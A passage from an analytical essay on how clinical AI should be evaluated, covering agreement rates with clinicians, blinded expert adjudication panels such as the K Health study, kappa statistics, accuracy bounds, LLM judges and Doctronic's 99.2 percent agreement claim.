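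Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives. Investors reward a company for FDA clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared product whether or not it helps patients. They propose tests on past data and then a prospective study of at least 500 patients before clearance, followed by a trial after clearance that measures outcomes in at least 2,000 patients. Patients could then use a product before the largest trial is finished, which partly addresses the complaint that outcome trials cause delay. But 2,000 patients may be too few. If 5 percent of patients normally die and the AI prevents a fifth of those deaths, there would be about 50 deaths in the group without the AI and 40 in the group with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

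The evidence for products that patients use directly has the same gap. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarizes a report in which Stanford and Harvard researchers found that few studies track whether these tools reduce missed diagnoses or improve health over time. The researchers warn that market pressure may push companies toward simulations and measures of how much patients use the product.

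### Privacy, messy records and conformity

One objection to Kaul and Khurshid's proposal is that training AI on patients' long-term records violates privacy. They reply that developers already train models on sensitive notes and images, and that the effect of a treatment is a fact about groups. Researchers can therefore use differential privacy, which adds random noise to calculations so that the results reveal very little about any one person. However, the noise hides the most detail in small groups, such as patients with rare diseases.

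American law requires electronic health records to use standard formats, but two hospitals can follow the same format and still mean different things by the same entry. Kaul and Khurshid accept that most databases are not ready for training AI on a large scale, and they expect the shift toward outcomes to take years. They point out that text was not ready either until developers invested heavily in preparing it. Some data are already available, including a free set of records on about 400,000 intensive-care patients.

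Others worry that a focus on treatment would devalue diagnosis and prediction, where medical AI has had its clearest successes. Kaul and Khurshid want that work to continue, but ask researchers to estimate how much it helps patients. One of their examples is software that spots growths called polyps during a colonoscopy. Finding as many polyps as possible is not necessarily best, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm and the procedure can injure the bowel.

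The practical argument for conforming is harder to answer, because hospitals are unlikely to use an AI that ignores guidelines and the consensus of their doctors. Kaul and Khurshid reply that AI should help resolve medicine's uncertainties. That is a good goal for research, but it doesn't help a hospital decide what to do now when an AI's estimate contradicts the guideline. λ represents this choice in Weisenthal's formula.

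### Predicting trials that have already finished

Kaul and Khurshid want to evaluate AI mainly by testing whether it can predict the results of completed experiments. For example, a researcher could tell the AI who took part in a finished trial of two blood-pressure drugs, what doses they received and how long the trial lasted. The AI would then estimate how many more strokes one drug prevented than the other, and the researcher would score the estimate by how close it came to the real result.

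This test has advantages over an agreement rate. Random assignment controls for most confounding, the test puts no new patients at risk, and an AI can score higher than any doctor. It also uses the trials that supporters of matching clinicians rely on, but doesn't assume that clinicians have drawn the right conclusions from them.

However, a trial's published result may be in the model's training data, so the model could reproduce the result instead of predicting it. Kaul and Khurshid warn about this leakage and propose training models mainly on patient records and keeping trials for evaluation. Another safeguard would be to test a model on trials whose results were published after its training ended.

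Existing benchmarks of trial prediction aren't much use for finding out which of two drugs is better for a patient, because their makers designed them to help drug companies save money. TrialBench counts a trial as negative if it failed to recruit enough patients, and CTO uses the drug company's share price to fill in some missing results.

Trials are also an imperfect reference standard. They can be too small, lose participants or enroll people quite unlike ordinary patients. Kaul and Khurshid reply that these flaws are part of a trial's known design, so a model can learn to predict the distorted result and separate the distortion from the drug's true effect. That should work for flaws that push results in a consistent direction, but less well for flaws whose effects vary unpredictably from trial to trial. Most trials also report an average effect, so predicting what a drug will do for one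 person requires further assumptions.

Testing whether an AI can predict a trial's result is different from testing the AI itself in a randomized trial. Kaul and Khurshid say new experiments involving AI may raise ethical and practical difficulties, and they treat the study of AI in use as a separate project that complements theirs. An AI could predict exactly how well two drugs work on average and still harm a patient by misdiagnosing her, or fail to help because her doctor ignored it. A program that only reminds doctors to check a kidney test might also save lives without being able to predict any trial's result.

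*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) makes this point more generally. Several recent studies have found that models perform much worse in use than in testing, and the paper attributes the gap to unstated assumptions, not to badly designed benchmarks. One such assumption is that the result a benchmark scores resembles the result that matters to patients, and no benchmark can test that assumption, however good it is. Kaul and Khurshid's proposed test is also a benchmark, so even if an AI predicted every past trial correctly, researchers would still have to follow patients to learn whether using it makes them healthier.

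## The case for having experts judge the disagreements

Supporters of adjudication treat each mismatch between an AI and a clinician as an open question. Experts who read the patient's record may prefer either choice or find both acceptable.

On this view, an agreement test is mainly useful for finding the cases that experts should review. If an AI and clinicians differ on 40 patients in 1,000, experts can spend most of their time on those 40. If the experts find a dangerous pattern in the AI's errors, the developers can fix it before any patient follows the AI's advice. If the experts mostly side with the AI, a trial becomes easier to justify. Unlike a simple agreement score, this method credits the AI when it is right and the doctor is wrong.

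### How to run a panel

For the invented woman with a bladder infection, the clinician chose trimethoprim and the AI chose nitrofurantoin. A careful study of many such cases would go roughly like this:

1. The clinician and the AI each commit to a plan before seeing the other's, working as far as possible from the same information.
2. A researcher puts both plans in the same format and removes anything that reveals which one is the AI's.
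3. Several experts who had no part in the patient's care rate each plan against her record, without seeing each other's ratings.
4. The experts grade mistakes by the harm they could do. A course of tablets that is two days too long is a smaller error than a drug she is allergic to.
5. The researchers measure how far the experts agree and settle differences by a rule they wrote down beforehand.
6. The experts also rate a random sample of the cases in which the AI and the clinician agreed.

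Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend most of these precautions. Their advice is about checking an LLM judge, a language model that grades another AI's work, but it suits any expert comparison. They recommend reviewing a sample of agreements as well, because both sides may have made the same error. Blinding matters because people's judgments tend to shift toward a suggestion they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. In a mammography study they cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

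It can be hard to tell anchoring from learning. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked a clinician to grade ten facts that an AI had flagged as critical omissions from medical notes. The clinician rated one of the ten as critical before seeing the AI's reasoning and six after reading it. The researchers attribute the change to details of the consultation that the clinician had not weighed in a fast first pass, but anchoring could have the same effect. They reported both sets of ratings, so readers can judge for themselves.

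### The K Health study

The best-known example of adjudication comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic. Its patients spend about five minutes answering questions in a chat. An AI from K Health combines the answers with the patient's health record and proposes a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. K Health built the AI from prediction models trained on a telehealth clinic's records, plus rules based on guidelines. It is not a large language model.

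In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied 461 visits from June and July 2024. Most of the patients had respiratory or urinary symptoms. The AI and the physician agreed in 262 visits, or 56.8 percent. To count as agreement, the diagnosis group, the drug and dose, the types of test and the referrals all had to match, so one extra urine test made a visit a mismatch.

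Four physicians with at least ten years' experience acted as adjudicators. Two of them independently reviewed each of the 199 mismatches, along with 85 of the matches chosen at random. They read the patient's answers and a transcript of the video visit, then graded both plans on a four-point scale. If their grades were more than one level apart, a third adjudicator reviewed the case and the three discussed it. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 461 visits:

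| Grade | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

If the physicians' decisions had been the reference standard, the AI would have been counted wrong in 43 percent of visits. But the adjudicators rated the AI's plan higher in 20.8 percent of visits and the physician's higher in 11.3 percent. Assuming that matching plans got equal grades, the AI got the higher grade in about 96 of the 199 mismatches and the physician in about 52, and the remaining quarter were tied. An AI can therefore have a low agreement rate with doctors and still be better than they are.

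The adjudicators also gave reasons, which a clinic could use to improve care. They most often criticized physicians for skipping tests or treating without them, departing from guidelines, and not sending patients to be seen in person. The AI's most common error was sending people, such as healthy young patients with COVID-19, to the emergency department unnecessarily. It also did worse when patients told the physician something they had not typed into the chat. For urinary symptoms, the adjudicators preferred the AI's plan in 40.8 percent of cases and the physician's in 9.2 percent, while for vaginal symptoms the two were even.

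The study has serious weaknesses as a test of the AI. The adjudicators knew which plan was the AI's, because the two came in different formats. K Health funded the study and its employees took part in the adjudication, although researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai were responsible for the design and led the interpretation. Physicians could see the AI's suggestions by scrolling down, and nobody knows how many did. The researchers chose symptoms that the AI had previously handled well, and left out 133 visits in which it had withheld advice because of uncertainty about how urgent the case was. They did not follow the patients afterwards.

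The panel in the Lima antibiotic study was blinded and favored the AI even more heavily, so a lack of blinding is unlikely to explain every result of this kind. However, that study also had company authors.

Another vendor's study also suggests that matching the expected diagnosis can be a poor guide to the quality of the care an AI proposes. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested an AI called Doctorina on 150 invented primary care cases. Physicians rated the tests and treatment it proposed. Whether Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the one assigned to the case correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.24 for tests and 0.14 for treatment, where 1 would be perfect). In 23 cases, it matched the diagnosis but its tests or treatment were rated below "good". In 14 others, it missed the diagnosis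 but its tests and treatment were both rated good or excellent.

### When experts disagree

Adjudication works only if experts can tell which decision was better. Misrai and colleagues asked three academic urologists to review the flags that an AI auditor had raised in 124 urology consultations. The urologists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines, but according to Abou Mrad and colleagues, their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair, which conventionally means a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 or less. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's opinion the researchers counted as correct.

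The adjudicators in the K Health study seem to have agreed much better, with an average kappa of 0.756. But the researchers calculated this from the final grades, after adjudicators whose grades were far apart had discussed the case. They needed a third adjudicator for 114 of the 199 mismatches and only 2 of the 85 matches, so the experts were less consistent on the mismatches, which were the cases they were there to settle. Zeltzer and colleagues accept that judging quality was partly subjective.

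Supporters of adjudication can reply that a plain agreement rate has the same problem, because it relies on the opinion of whichever clinician happened to see the patient. It also doesn't show how often a colleague would have chosen differently, which a panel at least measures.

Using a panel can reduce the error in individual experts' judgments. Suppose each expert picks the better plan 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of five would be right about 68 percent of the time. That is too unreliable for judging any one patient's case, but over several hundred disagreements it would usually be enough to show whether the AI or the clinicians did better overall. A panel would not correct mistakes that most of its experts share.

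Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest separating errors from defensible differences. A note either includes the instruction to seek emergency care or leaves it out, so if two experts disagree about that, one of them is wrong and adjudication can settle it. But good clinicians can differ on whether the note is complete enough. For questions like that, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting where the AI falls within the range of clinicians' views, without forcing a single answer. In the invented case, experts can check whether the woman took trimethoprim two months ago, but they may reasonably disagree about how much that should count against using it again. This is a good reply, but it means adjudication will leave some mismatches unsettled.

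### Judgment or guidelines?

Experts may also agree with each other because they have all read the same documents. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the grading criteria in HealthBench Professional "physician-adjudicated", but Kaul and Khurshid found that guidelines or similar documents directly support about 86 percent of the clinical criteria. The clinicians may have added something of their own only to the remaining 140 or so. If experts mostly repeat guidelines, a clinic could save their time by comparing the AI with the guidelines directly. The experts would also be unlikely to notice when a guideline is wrong.

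The K Health study is open to the same objection. Its scale defined optimal care partly as following guidelines, and K Health had built guideline rules into the AI. Some of the AI's lead may come only from following guidelines more closely than physicians did. How much this helps patients depends on the guideline. Not prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection is clearly right, because antibiotics don't work against viruses, but other recommendations have weaker evidence.

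Still, an expert who cites a guideline may have used judgment to decide that it applies. The K Health adjudicators had instructions to consider departures from guidelines in context. They could, for example, weigh a patient's travel plans when deciding whether antibiotics were justified for a borderline sinus infection. The 87-year-old woman's own physician spotted the prescribing cascade that OpenEvidence missed, and a panel could have spotted it too. Researchers can encourage this kind of reasoning by giving experts the results of relevant trials and asking them to explain any grade that rests on a guideline alone.

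### Thorough or wasteful?

A treatment plan with more tests can look more careful. Aran, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits, asked for treatment plans, and priced the tests and referrals at Medicare rates. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports an average cost of $314 a visit for the AI plans and $97 for the physicians' own. Plans from systems built for medicine cost no less than those from general chatbots.

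TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the 20 general-purpose models' recommendations cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' care plans. The physicians ordered no tests in 66.5 percent of the visits. Depending on the model, the AI added tests in 45 to 79 percent of those visits, often a standard set of blood tests. Telling the models to save money reduced the cost difference but did not eliminate it.

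Some of the extra care was probably worthwhile. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out, according to TechTarget. But unnecessary tests do harm. The models often suggested blood panels such as the comprehensive metabolic panel, which has 14 measurements. Laboratories usually set the normal range for each measurement so that about 95 percent of healthy people fall inside it. If the measurements were independent, about half of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result, and some would go on to further tests they didn't need.

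A panel that reads the record of a single visit sees none of this. It can easily imagine a disease that a test might have caught, but a false alarm comes later and someone else deals with it. The K Health scale may have added to this bias. In its examples, an unneeded throat culture was "reasonable", but a missing urine culture for a patient with repeated infections was "inadequate". That makes sense if the scale measures danger to one patient, but small excesses add up over thousands of visits. The adjudicators did mark the AI down for unnecessary emergency referrals, so they could recognize overuse when it was obvious.

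A study at two clinics in Nigeria gives a stronger reason to doubt panels that work from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes, without knowing which plans had AI help, preferred the assisted ones. Physicians at the clinics, who were also blinded but had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement. With AI help, fewer malaria tests came back negative, but more tests for urinary infection and anemia did, and health workers did not find significantly more cases.

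Blinding did not prevent this, so the more likely explanation is that the academic physicians had less information or were impressed by how the plans read. Supporters of adjudication could respond by using experts who examine the patient, as Abaluck and colleagues did. Examining patients is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

Researchers can also ask experts about overuse directly. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes a test in which 29 physicians rated each possible action in 100 cases by whether it would help or harm the patient. An AI gets separate scores for avoiding harm, for including everything important, and for "Restraint", its tendency to avoid care of doubtful value. Separate scores can reveal overtesting even when an AI is thorough. However, experts still have to agree on which care is doubtful,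 and they often don't. Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports that AI models can identify needless tests but have trouble where medical experts disagree.

### Expert time and the next step

Expert panels are expensive, though far cheaper than most trials. The K Health adjudicators did 684 reviews, which would have taken roughly 230 hours at about 20 minutes each. A company that updates its AI every few months would need to repeat much of this work.

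An LLM could judge the disagreements faster. Vatanparvar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, used a group of language models to score conversations between health AI agents and simulated patients on a five-point scale. The models' scores were within one point of the clinicians' scores 79 to 93 percent of the time, which was about as often as clinicians were within one point of each other, or more often. However, a model that consistently scored one point too high could still do well on this measure. In a pediatric study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, LLM judges passed at least 89 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. For now, LLM judges are more useful for choosing cases for experts to review than for replacing the experts, who also need to check some of the cases that the models passed.

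The riskier the change, the more evidence should follow a good panel result. For a narrow, low-risk change that is easy to reverse, Abou Mrad and colleagues think a blinded comparison and a monitored launch may be enough. For broad, high-risk changes, they want a study of the system in use. Researchers can make such a study more efficient by using the panel's results to decide where to look. In the K Health case, they could start with urinary symptoms, where the adjudicators saw the largest difference, and randomly assign patients to the AI's plan or the physician's only when the two plans differ. They could then count how many patients in each group recovered, came back or went to hospital.

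## How much an agreement rate can prove

Many studies report an agreement rate without having experts review the mismatches. A reader can still work out from that rate how accurate the AI could be if she can estimate how often the clinicians are right.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose clinicians make the right decision for 850 of 1,000 patients, and an AI makes the same decision as the clinicians for 810. Each patient has exactly one right decision. The researchers know these totals, but they don't know which decisions were right.

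In the worst case, the AI repeats all 150 of the clinicians' mistakes, so only 660 of the 810 matches are on the right decision. The clinicians are then right in all 190 mismatches, which means the AI is wrong in all of them and its accuracy is 66 percent.

In the best case, the AI and the clinicians are both right in all 810 matches. The clinicians are also right about 40 other patients, and the AI must be wrong about those because it chose something else. The AI could be right about all 150 patients whom the clinicians got wrong, which would make its accuracy 96 percent.

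The same reasoning works for any figures. If clinicians are right in a share p of cases and the AI agrees with them in a share a, then

a + p − 1 ≤ AI's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − p|

as long as a + p is at least 1. The lower limit is the agreement rate minus the clinicians' error rate, because at most 1 − p of the cases can be matches on a wrong decision. For the upper limit, suppose first that a is smaller than p. Then in at least p − a of the cases the clinicians are right and the AI chose something else, so it is wrong. If a is larger than p, there are more matches than right decisions by clinicians, so in at least a − p of the cases both are wrong. Either way, the AI's error rate is at least the gap between a and p.

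| Clinicians' accuracy (p) | Agreement rate (a) | Possible accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 81% | 66% to 96% |
| 85% | 99.2% | 84.2% to 85.8% |
| 60% | 99.2% | 59.2% to 60.8% |

An AI that agrees with clinicians 99.2 percent of the time, which is Doctronic's figure, can't be much better or worse than they are. That should disappoint a company that hopes to improve on clinicians. If the clinicians are right in 85 percent of 1,000 cases, they make 150 mistakes, and the AI repeats at least 142 of them because it disagrees with the clinicians in only 8 cases. An AI that was always right would agree with these clinicians only 85 percent of the time, so any higher agreement rate means that the AI shares some of their errors.

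At 81 percent agreement, the AI could be far better or far worse than the clinicians. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns companies that agreement with an imperfect comparison test will be poor if the new test is better, but can also be poor because the new test is worse. The agency knows of "no statistical solution" for telling the two apart.

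The last row of the table shows that even near-perfect agreement doesn't establish how good the clinicians are. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out that when two experts disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, but when they agree on everything, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

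### Do the AI and the clinicians make the same mistakes?

Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that the AI's mistakes have nothing to do with the clinicians' mistakes. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, made this assumption for software tested on imperfect human labels, and also worked out limits for when it fails. Suppose there are only two possible decisions, clinicians are right 85 percent of the time, and the AI's accuracy is q. The two then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with 81 percent agreement

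0.81 = 0.85q + 0.15(1 − q)

and q is about 94 percent. That is close to the top of the range, so a company would have good reason to like this assumption.

An AI that learned from what clinicians write probably makes some of the same mistakes they do. Medical tests that use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab, have the same problem. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalyzed a study that compared a rapid COVID-19 test with a laboratory PCR test. The rapid test appeared to miss 15.4 percent of infections. But if PCR misses 10 percent of infections and gives no false alarms, the rapid test missed between 20 and 23.9 percent. It had looked better because infections that both tests missed did not count against it. An AI will likewise look more accurate than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the clinicians it is compared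 with.

### When there is more than one right answer

The formula assumes that each patient has one right decision, but often several are acceptable, as with two ordinary antibiotics for a bladder infection. The AI could then have differed from the clinicians on those 40 extra patients without being wrong, so the range for 81 percent agreement becomes 66 to 100 percent. The range for 99.2 percent agreement doesn't change, because the AI is still wrong whenever it makes the same wrong decision as the clinicians.

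The formula also assumes that "agree" means making the same decision. If a study counts the same drug at a different dose as a match, the AI can agree with a clinician who is right and still be wrong, so even the lower limit no longer holds.

Physicians' disagreements give some idea of how often there is one right answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two per case, judged whether an AI's answer met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5 percent of the cases. Compared with questions without any uncertainty, the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when medicine itself had no clear answer. This suggests that more information would resolve some of the disagreements, so those cases may have had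 a right answer. But missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

Disagreement among clinicians also limits how high an agreement rate can reasonably go. If three of five doctors prefer one answer, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) treats the chance that another expert would choose it as 60 percent. The paper calculates that even an expert is very unlikely to score above 90 percent on a set of such cases. An AI that always chose the majority's answer would match individual doctors only about 60 percent of the time. So if a study reports nearly perfect agreement, either clinicians rarely differ on those decisions, or something else raised the figure, such as a loose definition of a match or clinicians having seen the AI's answer first.

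### Agreement by default

An AI can also have a high agreement rate because clinicians nearly always give the same answer. Suppose clinicians review 500 requests to renew a prescription. They approve 475 and refuse 25, perhaps because those patients need a blood test first. An AI that approves every request agrees with the clinicians 95 percent of the time without reading any records. But it also approves the 25 requests that the clinicians refused, which the review is meant to catch.

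Cohen's kappa exposes this AI. The formula, as *Beyond kappa* sets it out, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the clinicians and the AI would match if each kept its overall approval rate but their decisions were unrelated. The clinicians approve 95 percent of requests and the AI approves all of them, so by chance they would both approve 95 percent (0.95 × 1) and never both refuse. The observed agreement is also 95 percent, so kappa is 0.

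A second AI is more selective. It refuses 20 of the 25 requests that the clinicians refused, and wrongly refuses 19 of the other 475. Its agreement rate is almost the same as that of the AI that approves everything, but its kappa is much higher:

| AI and clinic | Agreement | Kappa | Refusals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything; clinicians refuse 25 of 500 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 of 25 |
| Selective; clinicians refuse 25 of 500 | 95.2% | 0.60 | 20 of 25 |
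| Selective; clinicians refuse 250 of 500 | 88.0% | 0.76 | 200 of 250 |

In the last row, the selective AI works at a clinic with many more problem requests. It catches the same share of refusals and raises false alarms at the same rate, yet its agreement falls and its kappa rises. Both figures depend on the clinic's patients as well as the AI, so it makes little sense to compare kappas from clinics with very different patients.

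*High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes a paradox in which raters agree on almost everything but get a low kappa because one outcome dominates. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that kappa unrealistically assumes raters guess. Two careful reviewers may approve nearly every request because nearly every request deserves approval. If both approve all 500 requests, chance agreement is 100 percent and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined even though the reviewers agree perfectly.

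An agreement rate can be lower than the approve-everything AI's and still show much more agreement beyond chance. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians judged whether a chatbot's answers met 911 criteria. They agreed on only 75.6 percent, but chance alone would have produced agreement on about half, so their kappa was 0.51.

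LLM judges can fail in the same way as the AI that approves everything. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which clinicians and a judge check whether each of 100 AI-written notes kept an instruction to seek emergency care. The judge passes five notes that the clinicians consider unsafe and rejects five that they consider safe, so it agrees with them on 90. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them. If only five are unsafe, it has missed them all, yet its agreement is still 90 percent. The second case is more realistic, since unsafe notes are hopefully rare in practice.

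### Regrading the HealthBench grader

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1, the LLM judge that grades answers in HealthBench, agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 items that asked whether an answer was free of factual errors. Two clinicians had labeled each of these:

| | Both clinicians: yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians: no |
|---|---|---|---|
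| GPT-4.1: yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: no | 221 | 208 | 205 |

By these counts, GPT-4.1 matched an individual clinician's label 78.5 percent of the time, and the two clinicians matched each other 75.4 percent of the time. So OpenAI's conclusion holds for this part of the data. But the dataset's only evidence about which labels were right is the clinicians' opinions.

Kaul and Khurshid therefore asked what the right answers could have been. GPT-4.1 and both clinicians gave the same label in 3,380 items, or 66.2 percent. If those labels are right and GPT-4.1 is wrong about everything else, its accuracy is 66.2 percent and the clinicians' is about 88 percent. The same agreement data also fit the possibility that GPT-4.1 is 100 percent accurate and the clinicians are about 79 percent accurate.

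The formula for the limits also gives these two results. The agreement rate is 78.5 percent in both, and only the clinicians' accuracy differs. When the clinicians' accuracy is 87.7 percent, the lower limit on the AI's accuracy is 66.2 percent. When the clinicians' accuracy is 78.5 percent, the upper limit on the AI's accuracy is 100 percent.

Neither extreme is likely. If, more moderately, clinicians are right whenever they agree with each other and GPT-4.1 is right on half of the items where they disagree, its accuracy would be about 79 percent and theirs about 88 percent. This assumption favors the clinicians, since two of them can easily make the same mistake, but it shows that a judge with "clinician-level agreement" could plausibly make many more errors than clinicians do. GPT-4.1's true accuracy could even be below 66.2 percent if it and both clinicians were sometimes wrong on the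 same item.

Kaul and Khurshid conclude that agreement has "no strict relationship with the truth". That is too strong when agreement is close to 100 percent and researchers know how accurate the clinicians are, because the AI's accuracy must then fall within a narrow range. Neither condition holds in HealthBench.

### Rare and serious errors

If an AI harmed 0.6 percent of patients, a study of 500 cases would have about a 5 percent chance of finding no harmful errors (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical convention, finding none in 500 cases therefore can't rule out harm rates up to about 0.6 percent.

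Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons reporting operations without deaths or complications. If nothing has gone wrong in n patients, and n is more than 30, the highest plausible risk is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 0.597 percent for 500 patients.

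This is only an upper limit, and the real rate could be zero. But an AI that handled a million renewals a year could make 6,000 harmful errors even if a study of 500 cases had found none. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 cases without harm. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If 50 of the 500 patients took a blood thinner, the study can't rule out a 6 percent rate of harm among them.

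Even these limits assume that the researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A study that only compares decisions doesn't follow patients, so "no harmful errors" means that reviewers saw nothing dangerous in the decisions themselves.

An agreement rate also gives every mismatch the same weight. Imagine two AIs that each differ from clinicians on five of 500 prescription renewals, so both have an agreement rate of 99 percent. One AI approves a 30-day supply in all five cases where the clinicians approved 90 days. The other does this in four cases, but in the fifth it tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week, which can be fatal.

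### A usable agreement report

The FDA discourages companies from describing a diagnostic test by overall agreement or kappa alone. It wants the full table of counts, along with separate agreement rates for positive and negative results. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for similar details about LLM judges, and for thresholds that researchers set in advance. For the selective AI at the first clinic, a report on these lines would include:

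- which clinicians took part, what information they and the AI had, whether anyone saw the other's decision first, and what counted as a match
- all four counts: both approved 456 requests, both refused 20, only the AI refused 19, and only the clinicians refused 5
- how many cases the researchers left out, and why
- the AI's agreement on refusals, 20 of 25 or 80 percent (95 percent confidence interval 61 to 91), and on approvals, 456 of 475 or 96 percent (94 to 97)
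- how often two clinicians, working separately, agreed on the same requests
- a description of each of the five missed refusals and how much harm it could have done, with an upper limit for any serious harm that did not occur

The wide interval for refusals matters most here. Only 25 of the study's 500 cases test whether the AI can catch a problem.

If an LLM judge did the scoring, readers also need its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90 percent of correct answers but also 30 percent of wrong ones. If half of an AI's answers are correct, this judge passes 60 percent of them all (45 percent that are correct and 15 percent that are wrong). A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true figure as (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. But researchers usually estimate those error rates from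 clinicians' labels, so the corrected score is only an estimate of the score clinicians would have given. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates may differ from one AI to another. When two AIs are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one score higher.

Researchers should keep the original counts after experts have reviewed the mismatches. In an example from the FDA, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9 percent. According to a reference standard, the new test was right in eight of the nine mismatches. If the researchers count those eight as agreements, the rate appears to rise to 99.5 percent. Settling the mismatches by coin flip would raise it too, because this procedure can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse.

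In the FDA's example, both tests were also wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agreed. Reviewing the nine mismatches shows that the new test made seven fewer errors than the old one, but not how many each made in total. The mismatches include one error by the new test and eight by the old one, while the true totals were eight and fifteen. To find the totals, researchers also have to apply the reference standard to at least a random sample of the matches.

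## Utah's prescription renewals and the 99 percent figure

In 496 of 500 urgent-care visits (99.2 percent), Doctronic's AI and a clinician proposed compatible treatment plans. The company later cited this result when it asked Utah to let its AI renew prescriptions. But the study used a loose definition of a match, and the clinicians received the AI's plan before they saw the patient.

### Five hundred urgent-care visits

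Hayat and colleagues studied consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first answered the AI's questions in a text chat that typically lasted about eight minutes. The AI then wrote a note with a summary of the symptoms, at least four possible diagnoses, and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video, and wrote a second note. An OpenAI language model then compared the two notes.

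| What the judge compared | Matches in 500 visits | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's first diagnosis with the clinician's | 405 | 81.0% |
| Any of the AI's top four diagnoses with the clinician's | 477 | 95.4% |
| The two treatment plans | 496 | 99.2% |

Nobody followed the patients afterwards, so the study can't show whether either plan worked.

### What counted as the same plan

Hayat and colleagues published the judge's instructions, which help explain the 99.2 percent. Two plans were consistent if they used "recognized alternatives for the same condition", if one contained all the key elements of the other plus extra ones, or if only one ordered a test before the same treatment. Under the first rule, trimethoprim and nitrofurantoin would probably have matched for the invented woman with a bladder infection. Physicians matched the AI only about half the time under the Lima study's much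 stricter definition.

The rule about extra elements favors an AI that covers several possibilities. One patient, a 66-year-old woman, had a sore throat with a thick white coating. The AI proposed an antifungal if she had thrush, penicillin if she had strep, and ibuprofen for the pain. The clinician diagnosed thrush and prescribed the antifungal, which counted as a match, but the plan could also have matched if the clinician had prescribed penicillin for strep. Such a plan is reasonable before there is a diagnosis, but it is also more likely to match the clinician's than a plan that commits to one treatment.

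The judge also rated, from 0 to 10, how similarly a physician would understand the patient's condition from the two notes. The average was 6.1. The instructions describe scores of 4 to 6 as "moderate differences" and 7 to 9 as close clinical agreement. This rating is compatible with the 99.2 percent figure because it covers symptoms and emphasis as well as treatment, and notes with "consistent" plans often differed in those other ways.

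A loose definition of agreement is defensible when the differences don't matter to the patient. The judge's instructions treat ibuprofen and naproxen as equivalent, and for most people with a sore back they are. But the researchers assumed, without checking, that matching plans would lead to similar results.

### Reading the AI's note first

Anchoring could also have raised the figure. A clinician who has just read that a patient probably has a virus may ask fewer questions about other causes, or accept a drug she would not have chosen herself. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

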